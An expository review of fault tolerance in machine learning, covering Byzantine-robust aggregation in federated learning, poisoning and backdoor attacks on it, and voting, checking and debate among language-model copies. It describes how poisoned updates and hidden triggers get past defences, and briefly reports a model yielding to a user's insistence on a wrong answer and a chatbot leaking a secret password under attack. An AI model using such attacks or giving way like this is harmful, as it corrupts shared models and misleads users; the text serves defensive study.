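Federated averaging weights clients by how much data they have, so a group with 2% of the data has 2% of the influence. Suppose a model has one parameter, the best value is 0 for most clients and 1 for the rare group, and errors count equally for both. The average settles at 0.02, which is almost useless to the group. A large network can do better by learning to recognise the group's inputs and treat them differently, but training pushes it only weakly in that direction if the group barely affects the average error.

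Training on pooled data in one place would give the group the same small weight, but federated learning adds further problems. If one client in 1,000 has the rare data and each round samples 300 clients, 74% of rounds include no such client, and those rounds may partly undo what the model learned from the last round that did. The group may also be harder to reach. Bonawitz and colleagues note that in some countries most people rarely have an unmetered connection, and that Google's system excluded phones with less than 2 gigabytes of memory. They had not seen these limits cause problems in practice, but expected this to vary with the application and the population.

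*WAFFLe* (2020) measured the gap in an experiment where most clients held odd digits and a minority held even ones. A single model trained by federated averaging performed almost 30% worse for the minority. Uneven availability can have a similar effect. *FedeRage* (2026) simulated 30 clients that were available at very different rates, and the standard methods practically never sampled the three rarest. Its own method was accurate for those three as well, so a server can partly correct for uneven participation, though it cannot learn from a client that never appears.

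### Replacing the server

Every update passes through the server, so a hardware fault, network outage or attack there can stop all training or corrupt the model (*Connectivity-Aware Client Selection in Decentralized Federated Learning*, 2026). Clients can keep using the model they already have during an outage, which makes it less serious.

Large operators also spread the server's work over many processes. In Google's 2019 system, if a process that collected updates crashed, the round lost only the phones connected to that process. If the process in charge of the round crashed, another restarted it from the last saved model. Like a replicated voter, this protects against crashes but not against a mistake in the formula.

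Decentralised federated learning has no central server. In its best-known form, gossip averaging, each client repeatedly averages its model with those of its neighbours in a network. Suppose clients A, B and C from the earlier example have the values 1.40, 0.80 and 1.20, and A and C can each reach only B. In each exchange, B takes the average of all three values, while A and C each combine two thirds of their own value with one third of B's. After one exchange they have 1.20, 1.13 and 1.07, and after two they have 1.18, 1.13 and 1.09. They are approaching 1.13, the plain average. (To reach the server's 1.10, they would also have to take account of how much data each client has.)

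Without a server, clients need several exchanges to reach the agreement that a server produces in one step, and until then their models differ. More connections speed up agreement but require more messages. With 100 clients, a server needs 200 messages per round to send out the model and collect the updates, while sending every client's model to every other client takes 9,900. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2021), in *Decentralized Federated Learning*, treat the balance between communication and agreement as the main design choice. A single failure can also split a sparse network. If A and C are connected only through B, they can't exchange anything once B fails.

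Some designs reduce these problems. In *Tram-FL* (2026), clients take turns training a single model and pass it from one to the next, which saves communication and computation. But the client holding the model can lose the latest progress unless another client keeps a copy. In *Distributed Federated Learning by Alternating Periods of Training*, Bhattacharyya and Kalaimani (2026) propose using several servers, each with its own clients, that periodically average their models. They prove that with suitable settings all the servers' models end up close to a common model.

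*Decentralized Federated Learning by Partial Message Exchange* (2026) cites experiments in which decentralised training matched or beat the accuracy of training with a server, though decentralised algorithms are harder to design and analyse. In all these exchanges, the clients are still meant to end up with the same model. Removing the server therefore removes one point of failure during training, but a defect in the finished model still reaches every client.

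## Faulty and malicious clients in federated learning

When a client drops out of training, the server can average the updates it still receives. A client that sends a wrong update is harder to handle, because the server has no correct update to compare it with. In a Byzantine fault, the client may send anything, including a deliberately misleading update. The cause may be innocent, such as a memory error, a miscalibrated scanner or a hospital that mixes up its labels. The server often can't tell these faults from sabotage, so engineers use the same defences against both.

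An attacker can tamper with a client's data or its software. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training examples, for instance by swapping labels, and the client computes its update in the normal way. In update poisoning (also called model poisoning), the attacker takes over the software and sends any update they choose. This allows more harmful updates but requires breaking into the device.

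### Why one client can control an average

Suppose a model has one parameter and five clients with equal amounts of data send the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100. The mean is 20.8, although four clients sent values close to 1. An attacker who knows the other updates can choose the result. The four honest updates add up to 4.0, so to make the average −5, the fifth client has to send −29.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that every rule that adds up the updates with fixed weights has this weakness. If client *i* sends *V*ᵢ and has the weight λᵢ, the last client can force any result *U* by sending

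*V*ₙ = (*U* − Σ λᵢ*V*ᵢ) / λₙ,

where the sum runs over the other clients. Giving a client less weight doesn't help, because the client can send a larger number to make up for it. Federated averaging is a rule of this kind, so it tolerates no Byzantine faults at all.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

A robust aggregation rule is meant to give a usable result even if some updates are arbitrary. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), Yin, Chen and colleagues analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately.

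To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the clients' values for each parameter and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if the number of clients is even. The median of the five updates above is 1.0. If fewer than half of the clients are faulty, the median lies within the range of the honest values, however extreme the faulty ones are.

To compute the trimmed mean, the server removes a fixed number of the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Removing one from each end leaves 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, with a mean of 1.03. The rule tolerates as many faulty clients as the number of values it removes from each end, because a faulty value then survives only if it lies within the range of the honest clients' values.

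Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. With *n* clients, of which up to *f* may be faulty, the server calculates the squared distance between every pair of updates. It gives each update a score, which is the sum of the squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours. The update with the lowest score becomes the result, and if several have the same score, the server takes the one from the client with the lowest number. For the five updates, with *f* = 1, each score uses the two nearest neighbours:

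| Client | Update | Two nearest updates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 and 0.9 | 0 + 0.01 = 0.01 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 and 0.9 | 0 + 0.01 = 0.01 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 5 | 100 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 9,781 + 9,801 = 19,582 |

Clients 2 and 3 have the same score, so Krum selects the update from client 2, which is 1.0.

Krum uses only the nearest neighbours because a simpler rule, choosing the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, fails when two clients cooperate. Suppose a sixth client joins and sends 20.8. The average of all six updates is then 20.8, and the average is always the point with the smallest total squared distance to the updates. The server would therefore select the sixth client's update, though it is far from the honest ones.

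| Rule | Result for the five updates | Faulty clients tolerated | Clients needed to tolerate one | Clients needed to tolerate two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20.8 | None | – | – |
| Median | 1.0 | Fewer than half | 3 | 5 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.03 | As many as it removes from each end | 3 | 5 |
| Krum | 1.0 | Fewer than (*n* − 2)/2 | 5 | 7 |

### What the guarantees assume

The mathematical guarantees also require honest clients to resemble each other. Yin and colleagues assume that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution, and they limit how widely and unevenly the resulting gradients may vary. (A gradient is the direction and size of the change to be made in training.) Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest updates are independent, come from the same distribution and are correct on average.

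Krum's proof also requires honest updates to be close together compared with the length of the true gradient. With five clients, one of them faulty, an honest update's typical distance from the true gradient must be less than about 24% of that gradient's length. Clients can meet this condition more easily by computing each update from more examples, but it gets harder as training nears the end because the gradient shrinks toward zero.

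If the assumptions hold, robustness costs little. Suppose each of *n* clients has *s* examples, and a share α of the clients is faulty. For a well-behaved class of problems (strongly convex ones, which have a single best solution), Yin and colleagues showed that no method can guarantee an error smaller than roughly

α/√*s* + 1/√(*sn*),

and that the trimmed mean achieves this, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The median also achieves it if each client has enough data. With 100 clients and 10,000 examples each, the second term is 0.001. If 10% of the clients are faulty, the first term is also 0.001, so the faulty clients add about as much error as there would be without them.

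The formula leaves out the number of parameters, *d*. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), Yin and colleagues rely on a strong assumption about how each parameter's gradient varies. Under a weaker assumption, small errors in each parameter can add up, and the total error that faulty clients cause with either the median or the trimmed mean can be √*d* times as large as with the best known methods. For a model with 1.4 million parameters, like Gboard's early word predictor, √*d* is about 1,200.

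### Attacks that robust rules don't stop

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that a harmful update can be close to the honest ones, contrary to what early defences assumed. The corrupt clients all made small changes in the same direction to many parameters, keeping the changes within the honest clients' normal spread. They could estimate this spread from their own data, so they did not need access to the honest clients' data. When 20% of the clients were corrupt, the accuracy of a model trained on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, fell by 50%. The attack got past every defence that existed at the time, including Krum and the trimmed mean.

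The median's guarantee does not prevent an attack that pushes the model slightly in the same direction every round. The median stays within the range of the honest clients' values, but it can sit near one edge of that range each time, and the small errors can add up to a large change in the model.

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, designed attacks to fit particular aggregation rules. Their attack on Krum raised a network's error rate on handwritten digits from 11% to 75%. They point out that this doesn't contradict the proofs, which describe how the error shrinks as clients and data increase but leave out constant factors that can determine whether a model is useful in practice. Fang and colleagues also tried having the server test updates on its own examples and reject those that made the model worse. The better of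 the two versions worked against the attack on the trimmed mean but not against the attack on Krum.

Other attackers may want the model to work normally except on inputs they choose. They use a hidden trigger, or backdoor, a feature that makes the model give the attacker's answer. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign if the sign has a particular sticker. Tests on ordinary images would not reveal the backdoor.

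In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) tested hidden triggers in a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants. Eight compromised participants were enough to make the model give the attacker's word half of the time when the trigger appeared. Data poisoning alone required 400 compromised participants for the same effect. Krum made the attack more effective. It selects a single client's update, so if that client is malicious, no honest updates dilute the result.

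### How many clients an attacker could control

Researchers studying attacks often assume that an attacker controls up to 25% of the clients. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, consider this unrealistic for large systems. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. They estimate that buying a phone to compromise costs about $25, so the attack would cost over $6 billion. An attacker might instead work inside the company that makes the app, but could then probably control the server too, and no aggregation rule would help.

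Shejwalkar and colleagues propose realistic upper limits of about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for update poisoning. They tested attacks at these levels on systems that used plain averaging:

| Task | Accuracy without attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Update poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
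| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives different losses for FEMNIST, about 5 percentage points from data poisoning and 2 from update poisoning.)

With robust rules, attacks at these levels lowered accuracy by at most 1 percentage point. Norm bounding, a much simpler defence, did about as well. It shortens any update that exceeds a fixed length and then takes the ordinary average. With a limit of 2, the five updates from the earlier example would become 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 2, with a mean of 1.2. Norm bounding checks each client's update once, whereas Krum compares every pair, or about 12.5 million pairs in a round with 5,000 clients. Limiting how many examples each client may contribute was also very effective against data poisoning.

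The results for robust rules and norm bounding are strong evidence that crude sabotage of a large system is difficult. The claim that plain averaging is also "highly robust" is less well supported. Losses of 9 or 10 points are not negligible, and Shejwalkar and colleagues describe even a smaller drop, from 85% to between 78% and 82%, as significant for a real service. They also measured a model's highest accuracy during training, which is fair only if the operator notices when the model gets worse and returns to an earlier version.

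Plain averaging also benefited from sampling few clients per round. If 0.01% of clients are compromised and each round samples 50, 0.5% of rounds include a compromised client. With 5,000 clients per round, which the study gives as the upper end for real systems, 39% of rounds would include one. Shejwalkar and colleagues confirm that larger rounds strengthen update poisoning against plain averaging.

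The study by Shejwalkar and colleagues covers only attacks that reduce overall accuracy, so its results do not refute the work on hidden triggers. The experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues used eight malicious participants out of 80,000, which is exactly the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic.

### Federations of four to six hospitals

Shejwalkar and colleagues treat federations of organisations separately, arguing that update poisoning is impractical there because banks and hospitals have contracts with each other and professionals maintain their software. In their simulations with 50 organisations, data poisoning had no effect even on plain averaging, since the honest members far outnumbered the bad ones. But in a federation of four hospitals, one faulty member is a quarter of the total, and a contract does not prevent labelling mistakes.

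Zhang and colleagues note that researchers have usually tested defences in isolation and against only a few attacks. To allow fairer comparisons, they built a benchmark with 15 attacks and 17 defences. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) uses records from real medical centres: heart disease data from four hospitals, breast cancer data from six regions and images of skin lesions from six centres. In more than 54,000 training runs, Malkani made each member of a federation the attacker in turn, and also tried every pair of attackers in the six-member federations. The models were simple, so large networks might behave differently.

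The aggregation rule Krum needs at least five clients to tolerate one faulty one, so four hospitals can't use it. With four hospitals, trimming one value from each end leaves the middle two, so the trimmed mean equals the median.

With one attacker and all members weighted equally, plain averaging lost 8.8 points on the breast cancer data and 9.4 on the skin images, on average over the attacks. Robust rules reduced the loss to 1.5 to 2.9 points on the breast cancer data and 2.2 to 5.5 points on the skin images. They made almost no difference on the heart data, where models ended at 64% to 65% accuracy with or without them.

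Malkani also tested a version of the attack that stays within the honest clients' spread. On the heart data, it lowered accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by 9.5 points when the server used the median as a defence, but by only 0.3 points when it used plain averaging. The defence therefore caused nearly all of the damage. This attack was the mildest of all by average accuracy, so an operator who checked only the average could have missed it.

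Rejecting a bad update also loses whatever the client's good data would have contributed. To measure this loss, Malkani repeated the training without the attacking hospital. The drop in performance from full, honest participation to the hospital's absence is due to the missing data, and any further drop is due to the attack. The table shows what happened when the largest skin centre, with 53% of the images, turned malicious. "Weighted" means centres with more data counted for more.

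| Rule | Accuracy, all honest | Lost with the data | Lost to the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 49.6% | 10.6 | 8.5 | 30.5% |
| Average, weighted | 54.8% | 15.9 | 17.6 | 21.3% |
| Median | 44.3% | 7.5 | 3.8 | 33.0% |
| Median, weighted | 48.9% | 11.4 | 25.1 | 12.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 46.5% | 9.1 | 2.3 | 35.1% |
| Trimmed mean, weighted after trimming | 48.8% | 12.1 | 3.0 | 33.7% |
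| Centred clipping | 49.4% | 10.4 | 2.9 | 36.1% |

(The final column follows from the others. The attack figures leave out the attack within the honest spread, which this method can't measure properly.)

With the median, the trimmed mean and centred clipping, most of the loss came from the missing data, which no aggregation rule can replace. These robust rules limited the rest of the loss, but the median and the trimmed mean also made results worse when nobody attacked. The unweighted trimmed mean was 3.1 points worse than plain averaging when all the centres were honest and 4.6 points better when the largest one attacked. On these figures, choosing it over plain averaging would improve the expected result only if the chance of such an attack were above 40%. Centred clipping did better than the other robust rules in both situations. It keeps every update but limits how far each one can pull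 the result away from a reference point, much as norm bounding does.

The weighted median failed because one centre had more than half of the weight. The server finds a weighted median by sorting the clients' values and adding up their weights until it reaches half of the total. A client with 53% of the weight always covers that halfway point, so its value becomes the result whatever the others send. The other five centres had practically no influence when the largest was honest, and when it attacked, the model performed little better than random guessing. Malkani recommends removing outliers by client count, and only then weighting the remaining updates by data.

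### Honest clients that look faulty

Suppose the fifth client in the original example is an honest hospital with unusual patients, and it sends 2.0 instead of 100. The median is still 1.0, the trimmed mean is still 1.03, and Krum still selects 1.0, so the hospital's data has no more effect than the attacker's number did. Plain averaging would have given 1.2.

When clients' data differ a lot, an aggregation rule such as the median can cancel out every client's update. Suppose three honest clients train a model with three parameters, and each client's data leads to a change in a different parameter, so the updates are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). For every parameter, two of the three values are 0, so the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0) and the model learns nothing. Averaging would have increased each parameter by 1/3. A median may also remove the small influence that a group with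 2% of the data has under federated averaging.

Malkani measured each client's influence when all the clients were honest. The median, the trimmed mean and centred clipping all gave the least influence to clients whose updates were furthest from the rest. On the heart data, the client with the least influence was the smallest hospital, in Switzerland. Its influence under the median fell to about half an equal share. That probably did not harm the model overall, since the hospital had only 30 training patients. Average accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 70.9% under plain averaging.

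In the skin images, the largest centre sent the most unusual updates. The median cut its influence to about half an equal share, and overall accuracy fell from 49.6% to 44.3%. The smallest centre gained influence. Which clients lose influence therefore depends on the data, and an operator can't assume it will always be the small ones.

Krum can lose even more, because it discards all the updates except one. On the breast cancer data, it selected the update from Canada, the smallest region (40 training patients), more than four times as often as it would have under equal selection. It scored 69.0 on a standard measure of survival prediction, compared with 82.0 for plain averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found a large loss on CIFAR10, with 1,000 clients and no attack. Krum reached 46.9% accuracy and plain averaging reached 86.6%. Multi-Krum, which averages several of the best-scoring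 updates, reached 86.2%, so most of the loss came from using a single update.

One way to protect unusual clients is to make the updates more alike before applying a robust rule. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for testing attacks and defences, includes this step, called pre-aggregation. In a version called bucketing, the server divides the clients into random groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. An unusual client then has some effect through its group. But a faulty client also spoils its whole group, so the server needs more than twice as many groups as there are faulty clients. To tolerate one faulty hospital, for example, the server needs at least three groups, so it can group hospitals in pairs if there are six but not if there are four.

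### Encryption that hides the updates

Federated learning keeps training data on the clients, but a client's update can still reveal sensitive information about that data. Many systems therefore use secure aggregation, a form of encryption that lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any single one.

In one method, pairs of clients agree on secret random numbers. Suppose two clients have the updates 0.9 and 1.0 and agree on the number 50. One adds it and sends 50.9, and the other subtracts it and sends −49.0. Neither number reveals the original update, but their sum is still 1.9. If all five clients from the earlier example do this with each other, the server learns only that the total is 104. It can calculate the mean, 20.8, but it can't tell whether one client had an update of 100 or all five had updates of 20.8.

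The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all need the individual updates, so they don't work with secure aggregation, which encrypts each update so that the server can't inspect it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say that secure aggregation also makes attacks easier, because the server can neither detect an unusual update nor trace it to a client. The server can't enforce norm bounding either. Clients could shorten their own updates before encrypting them, but a compromised client could skip that step unless it had to prove that it had done it.

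A partial solution is to encrypt the updates within small groups, so that the server sees only each group's sum and can take a median over the group averages. This loses some privacy, because a sum over ten clients reveals more about each of them than a sum over a thousand. It also loses some robustness. With 100 clients in ten groups of ten, five faulty clients in different groups can spoil half of the averages and make the median unreliable, whereas a median over 100 visible updates would tolerate 49 faulty clients. Researchers continue to propose systems that combine robust rules with encryption. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026), for example, describes one for sharing information about security threats between connected devices.

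Google's newer system avoids part of the conflict. Phones upload encrypted examples, and sealed processors do the training. Because phones no longer compute updates, a compromised phone can only send false examples, which is the weaker of the two kinds of attack. A program inside the sealed processor could also check individual contributions without revealing them to anyone.

All these defences depend on a server that applies the rule correctly. Blanchard and colleagues assume a reliable server and suggest replicating it if necessary. Replication doesn't help if the operator deliberately leaves out certain clients or changes the result. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) proposes that auditors check the server's calculations, so that it can't depart from the agreed rule undetected. The audit would not catch a harmful update that the rule accepts.

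## One language model asked many times

A single model can provide redundancy if its answers vary from run to run. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs on the same question can reach different answers. An operator can run one model several times and take the most common answer. This removes mistakes that the model makes in only some runs, but not a mistake that it makes in most of them.

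### Self-consistency

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard version of this method. The operator prompts the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, samples several solutions, ignores the reasoning and takes the most common final answer. One of the paper's questions describes a 60-mile bike trip with one stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end, and asks for the distance between the stops. When Google's PaLM model always chose the most likely next word, it did not subtract the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two randomly sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways.

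On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a vote over 40 samples raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Five or ten samples usually gave most of the gain. Random sampling was also a better way to vary the answers than changing the prompt. LaMDA, an older Google model, solved 17.1% of the problems without voting, 19.2% with a vote over 40 different orderings of the examples in its prompt, and 27.7% with a vote over 40 random samples.

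Wang and colleagues expected correct solutions to agree more often than incorrect ones, because there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. If it is asked five times and ties are broken at random, the most common answer is right about 60% of the time.

If there is only one possible wrong answer, a majority vote over five samples raises a 60% chance of being right to 68%, but lowers a 40% chance to 32%. In both cases, more samples make the vote more likely to pick the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is right.

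Separate samples on the same question are independent, as Condorcet's theorem requires, but they may not meet its other condition, that each is right more than half the time. With more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common to win the vote. Eckhardt and Lee's model describes repeated sampling exactly, with θ(*x*) as the share of samples that are wrong on question *x*. For a language model, anyone can estimate θ(*x*) by asking the same question repeatedly.

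### When more samples make results worse

*Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) tested this on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. In one experiment, the model chose among four verdicts on each of 500 factual claims. The accuracy of the vote rose and then fell as the number of samples grew from 2 to 1,000. On one claim, the model gave the right verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so a vote over many samples was almost certain to be wrong.

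A mixture of easy and hard questions can produce this rise and fall. Suppose all questions have two possible answers, 60% of them are easy (the model is right 85% of the time) and 40% are hard (it is right 40% of the time):

| Samples | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 40% | 67% |
| 5 | 97% | 32% | 71% |
| 21 | over 99.9% | 17% | 67% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 60% |

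The first few votes help a lot on the easy questions, which then have little room to improve, while the hard ones keep getting worse. If α is the share of easy questions, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the model's chances of being right on easy and hard ones, Chen and colleagues showed that accuracy in a case like this peaks at about

*K*\* = 2 log[α(2*p*₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2*p*₂))] / log[*p*₂(1 − *p*₂) / (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]

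samples. For the table, this gives 5.2.

Average accuracy can also hide losses on individual questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from each of two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%, but lowered its chance of being right on 56.6% of the questions. Llama-3-8B's average rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, while its chance of being right fell on 65.7% of the questions. These counts include questions that the models rarely answered correctly, where voting could lower accuracy only slightly. But on the question where voting hurt Qwen most, its chance of being right fell by 47 percentage points.

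If an operator had known which questions to put to a vote, Qwen could have gained an estimated 10 to 12 points over a single sample, compared with fewer than 3 from voting on every question. Bahuguna tried using early agreement to choose the questions, accepting the leading answer if at least six of the first eight samples agreed and otherwise voting with all 64. This saved about a third of the samples but did not improve accuracy. Llama's leading answer was right only 28.6% of the time on the questions where its samples agreed most, which was worse than on those where they agreed least.

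### Models that reason before they answer

Newer language models often reason at length before they answer. To isolate how this affects voting, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, keeping everything else the same, including the models' parameters. Each model answered every question eight times.

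Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question match. If *n* samples are wrong and *n*ₐ of them give the wrong answer *a*, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong samples match is

*C* = Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

For example, if four samples are wrong and their answers are 12, 12, 12 and 15, *C* is 6/12, or 50%. Turning on reasoning raised the average in all ten comparisons (two models on five datasets). On a set of 500 maths problems, it rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model and from 30% to 49% for the larger one. The difference remained when Althoubi compared only questions that were hard for the model both with and without reasoning.

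This should make voting less useful, because wrong answers that match can win. But reasoning also made the models right more often. Fewer than half of the samples were right on an average of 36.9% of questions without reasoning and 13.6% with it. The two effects roughly cancelled out: across all eight models and modes in the study, going from one sample to eight on the maths problems removed about a quarter of the errors with or without reasoning. This raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points without reasoning and only 1.1 points with it, because there were fewer errors to remove.

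One sample is enough for most of these maths problems if the model solves 98% of them at the first attempt, according to *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025). Althoubi's models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest models.

Agreement is still some evidence that an answer is right. On datasets other than the 500 maths problems, a correct answer from the smaller Qwen3 model had more agreement than an incorrect one about 81% of the time with reasoning on, and 87% with it off. That may be good enough for deciding which answers a person should check first, but it is weak protection against confident, repeated mistakes. Althoubi also tried weighting the votes by other signs of confidence, but none of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and dataset was significantly better than a plain vote.

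When a model's most frequent answer is wrong, correcting it therefore requires another source of information, such as running a program to check a calculation or asking a different model. These checks can also replace right answers with wrong ones. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) recommends counting corrections and new errors separately, because methods with similar gains in accuracy can differ greatly in how many right answers they make wrong.

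### Copies that check instead of answering

Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, use copies of a language model as checkers. One model, the generator, drafts a response, and *n* checkers separately vote on whether it is acceptable. If at least *k* approve, the system releases the response; otherwise, the generator drafts a new one. They claim that the failure rate falls exponentially as the operator spends more on checking.

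Suppose a share *b* of drafts is bad, and a checker approves a good draft with probability *a*₉ and a bad one with probability *a*ᵦ. If *P*(*a*) is the chance that at least *k* of *n* checkers approve when each does so with probability *a*, then

failure rate = *bP*(*a*ᵦ) / (*bP*(*a*ᵦ) + (1 − *b*)*P*(*a*₉)).

The denominator is the chance that a draft passes at all. Dividing the cost of one draft and its checks by this number gives the average cost of a released response.

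Watts and Sokol tried the system on two tasks. In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved an algebra problem and a user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model ended up with a wrong answer in 62 of 100 trials. In the second, a customer-service chatbot running on GPT-3.5 had to keep a password secret, and one attack made it leak the password in 11 of 50 trials. With six checkers, wrong answers fell to 15.6% in the first task and leaks fell to 3.2% in the second. The first task cost 6.6 times as much as without checkers.

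(The paper gives the threshold as four approvals out of six. But its predictions for this experiment, 15.5% and 2.2%, match the formula only if the threshold is three. With four, the formula gives 3.7% and 0.4%.)

These improvements are useful, but Watts and Sokol extrapolate far beyond what they measured. The lowest failure rate they measured was 3.2%, and they estimate that a rate of one in a trillion would cost about 109 times as much as an unchecked response in the first task and 160 times as much in the second.

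The extrapolation depends on what kind of independence the checkers have. Separate runs of a checker on the same draft are independent, and the proof needs only this. The simple formula above also assumes that all bad drafts have the same chance of approval. In the password test, the checkers approved 32 of the generator's 168 leaking drafts, or 19%, while the formula predicts 8%. Watts and Sokol therefore prefer a second estimate that gives each sampled draft its own approval rate, and their figures of 109 and 160 come from that estimate.

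The proof also assumes that the draft with the highest approval rate is safe. Adding checkers and raising the threshold makes the system converge on the draft that checkers approve most often, just as adding samples makes a vote converge on the model's most common answer. Suppose one draft in 10,000 contains a subtle error, and checkers approve these flawed drafts 97% of the time but good drafts only 95% of the time. For any number of checkers and any threshold, a flawed draft is at least as likely to pass as a good one, so the failure rate can't fall below one in 10,000, which is 100 million times higher than one in a trillion. A sample of 100 drafts, like the one in the algebra task, would have only a 1% chance of containing such an error.

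Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee this condition when the number of possible responses is so large, and they recommend separate tests before any high-stakes use. Butler and Finelli's objection applies here too, because no feasible test could confirm a rate of one in a trillion. Unlike self-consistency, checking can work even when bad drafts are more common than good ones, as they were in the algebra task, provided the checkers can tell them apart.

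### Debate between copies

In a debate, several copies of the model answer a question separately, see each other's answers and reasoning, and then answer again. After a fixed number of rounds, the system takes a vote. The exchange is meant to let a good argument from one copy change the others' answers.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debates among five copies with a plain vote on the copies' first answers. The table shows the accuracy of two small models when every copy could see all the others' answers:

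| Model and task | One copy | Plain vote | Debate, 2 rounds | Debate, 3 rounds | Debate, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 81% | 99% | 76% | 67% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, school maths | 87% | 94% | 89% | 85% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | 79% | 79% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of 7 tasks | 72% | 77% | 74% | 71% | 71% |
| Llama3.1-8B, average of 7 tasks | 62% | 72% | 69% | 68% | 68% |

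Debate helped slightly on the medical questions, but on average the plain vote was better and needed no further rounds. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the two methods scored almost the same. Giving the copies different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, raised debate's score on the medical questions to 84%, compared with 82% for a vote among the same roles.

Choi and colleagues explain the weak results with a simple model of how copies revise their answers. Each copy gives every possible answer a weight and chooses an answer with a probability proportional to its weight. When it sees the group's answers, its own included, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for each copy that gave it. Suppose all five copies start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. If four of the five answer correctly, the weights become 7 and 3, and the chance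 of a right answer rises to 70%. If only two do, the weights become 5 and 5, and the chance falls to 50%. On average three are right, which gives 6 and 4, or 60% again. In this model, the chance of a right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current one.

Debate can still make the final vote worse, because it makes the copies more alike. If five copies are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 68% of the time. If debate leads them all to adopt the answer of one randomly chosen copy, each is still right 60% of the time, but the vote's accuracy falls to 60% because they now all make the same errors. If they all adopt the majority's answer instead, the vote stays at 68%, so debate doesn't improve it.

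The arithmetic results look worse than this. The vote was right 67% of the time, well below the 81% that one copy achieved alone. Unless two of the five copies were still right in nearly every vote that went wrong, the average copy must have become less accurate during the debate. Copies apparently gave up correct answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

Errors spread especially easily when one copy writes the group's answer. In another version of the debate, a central copy read all the answers and wrote the updated response, and Qwen's accuracy on arithmetic after two rounds was only 43%.

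The main objection to the martingale argument is that it treats right and wrong answers as equally persuasive, whereas debate is supposed to work because a valid argument is easier to recognise than to find. Choi and colleagues tested an idealised version of debate in which a copy that reached the right answer never changed it. Qwen's average accuracy rose to about 83%, so debate could help a lot if copies could recognise correct answers. No real system knows which answers are correct, so as a substitute they had copies favour the majority's answer. Average accuracy was then about 76%, no better than a plain vote.

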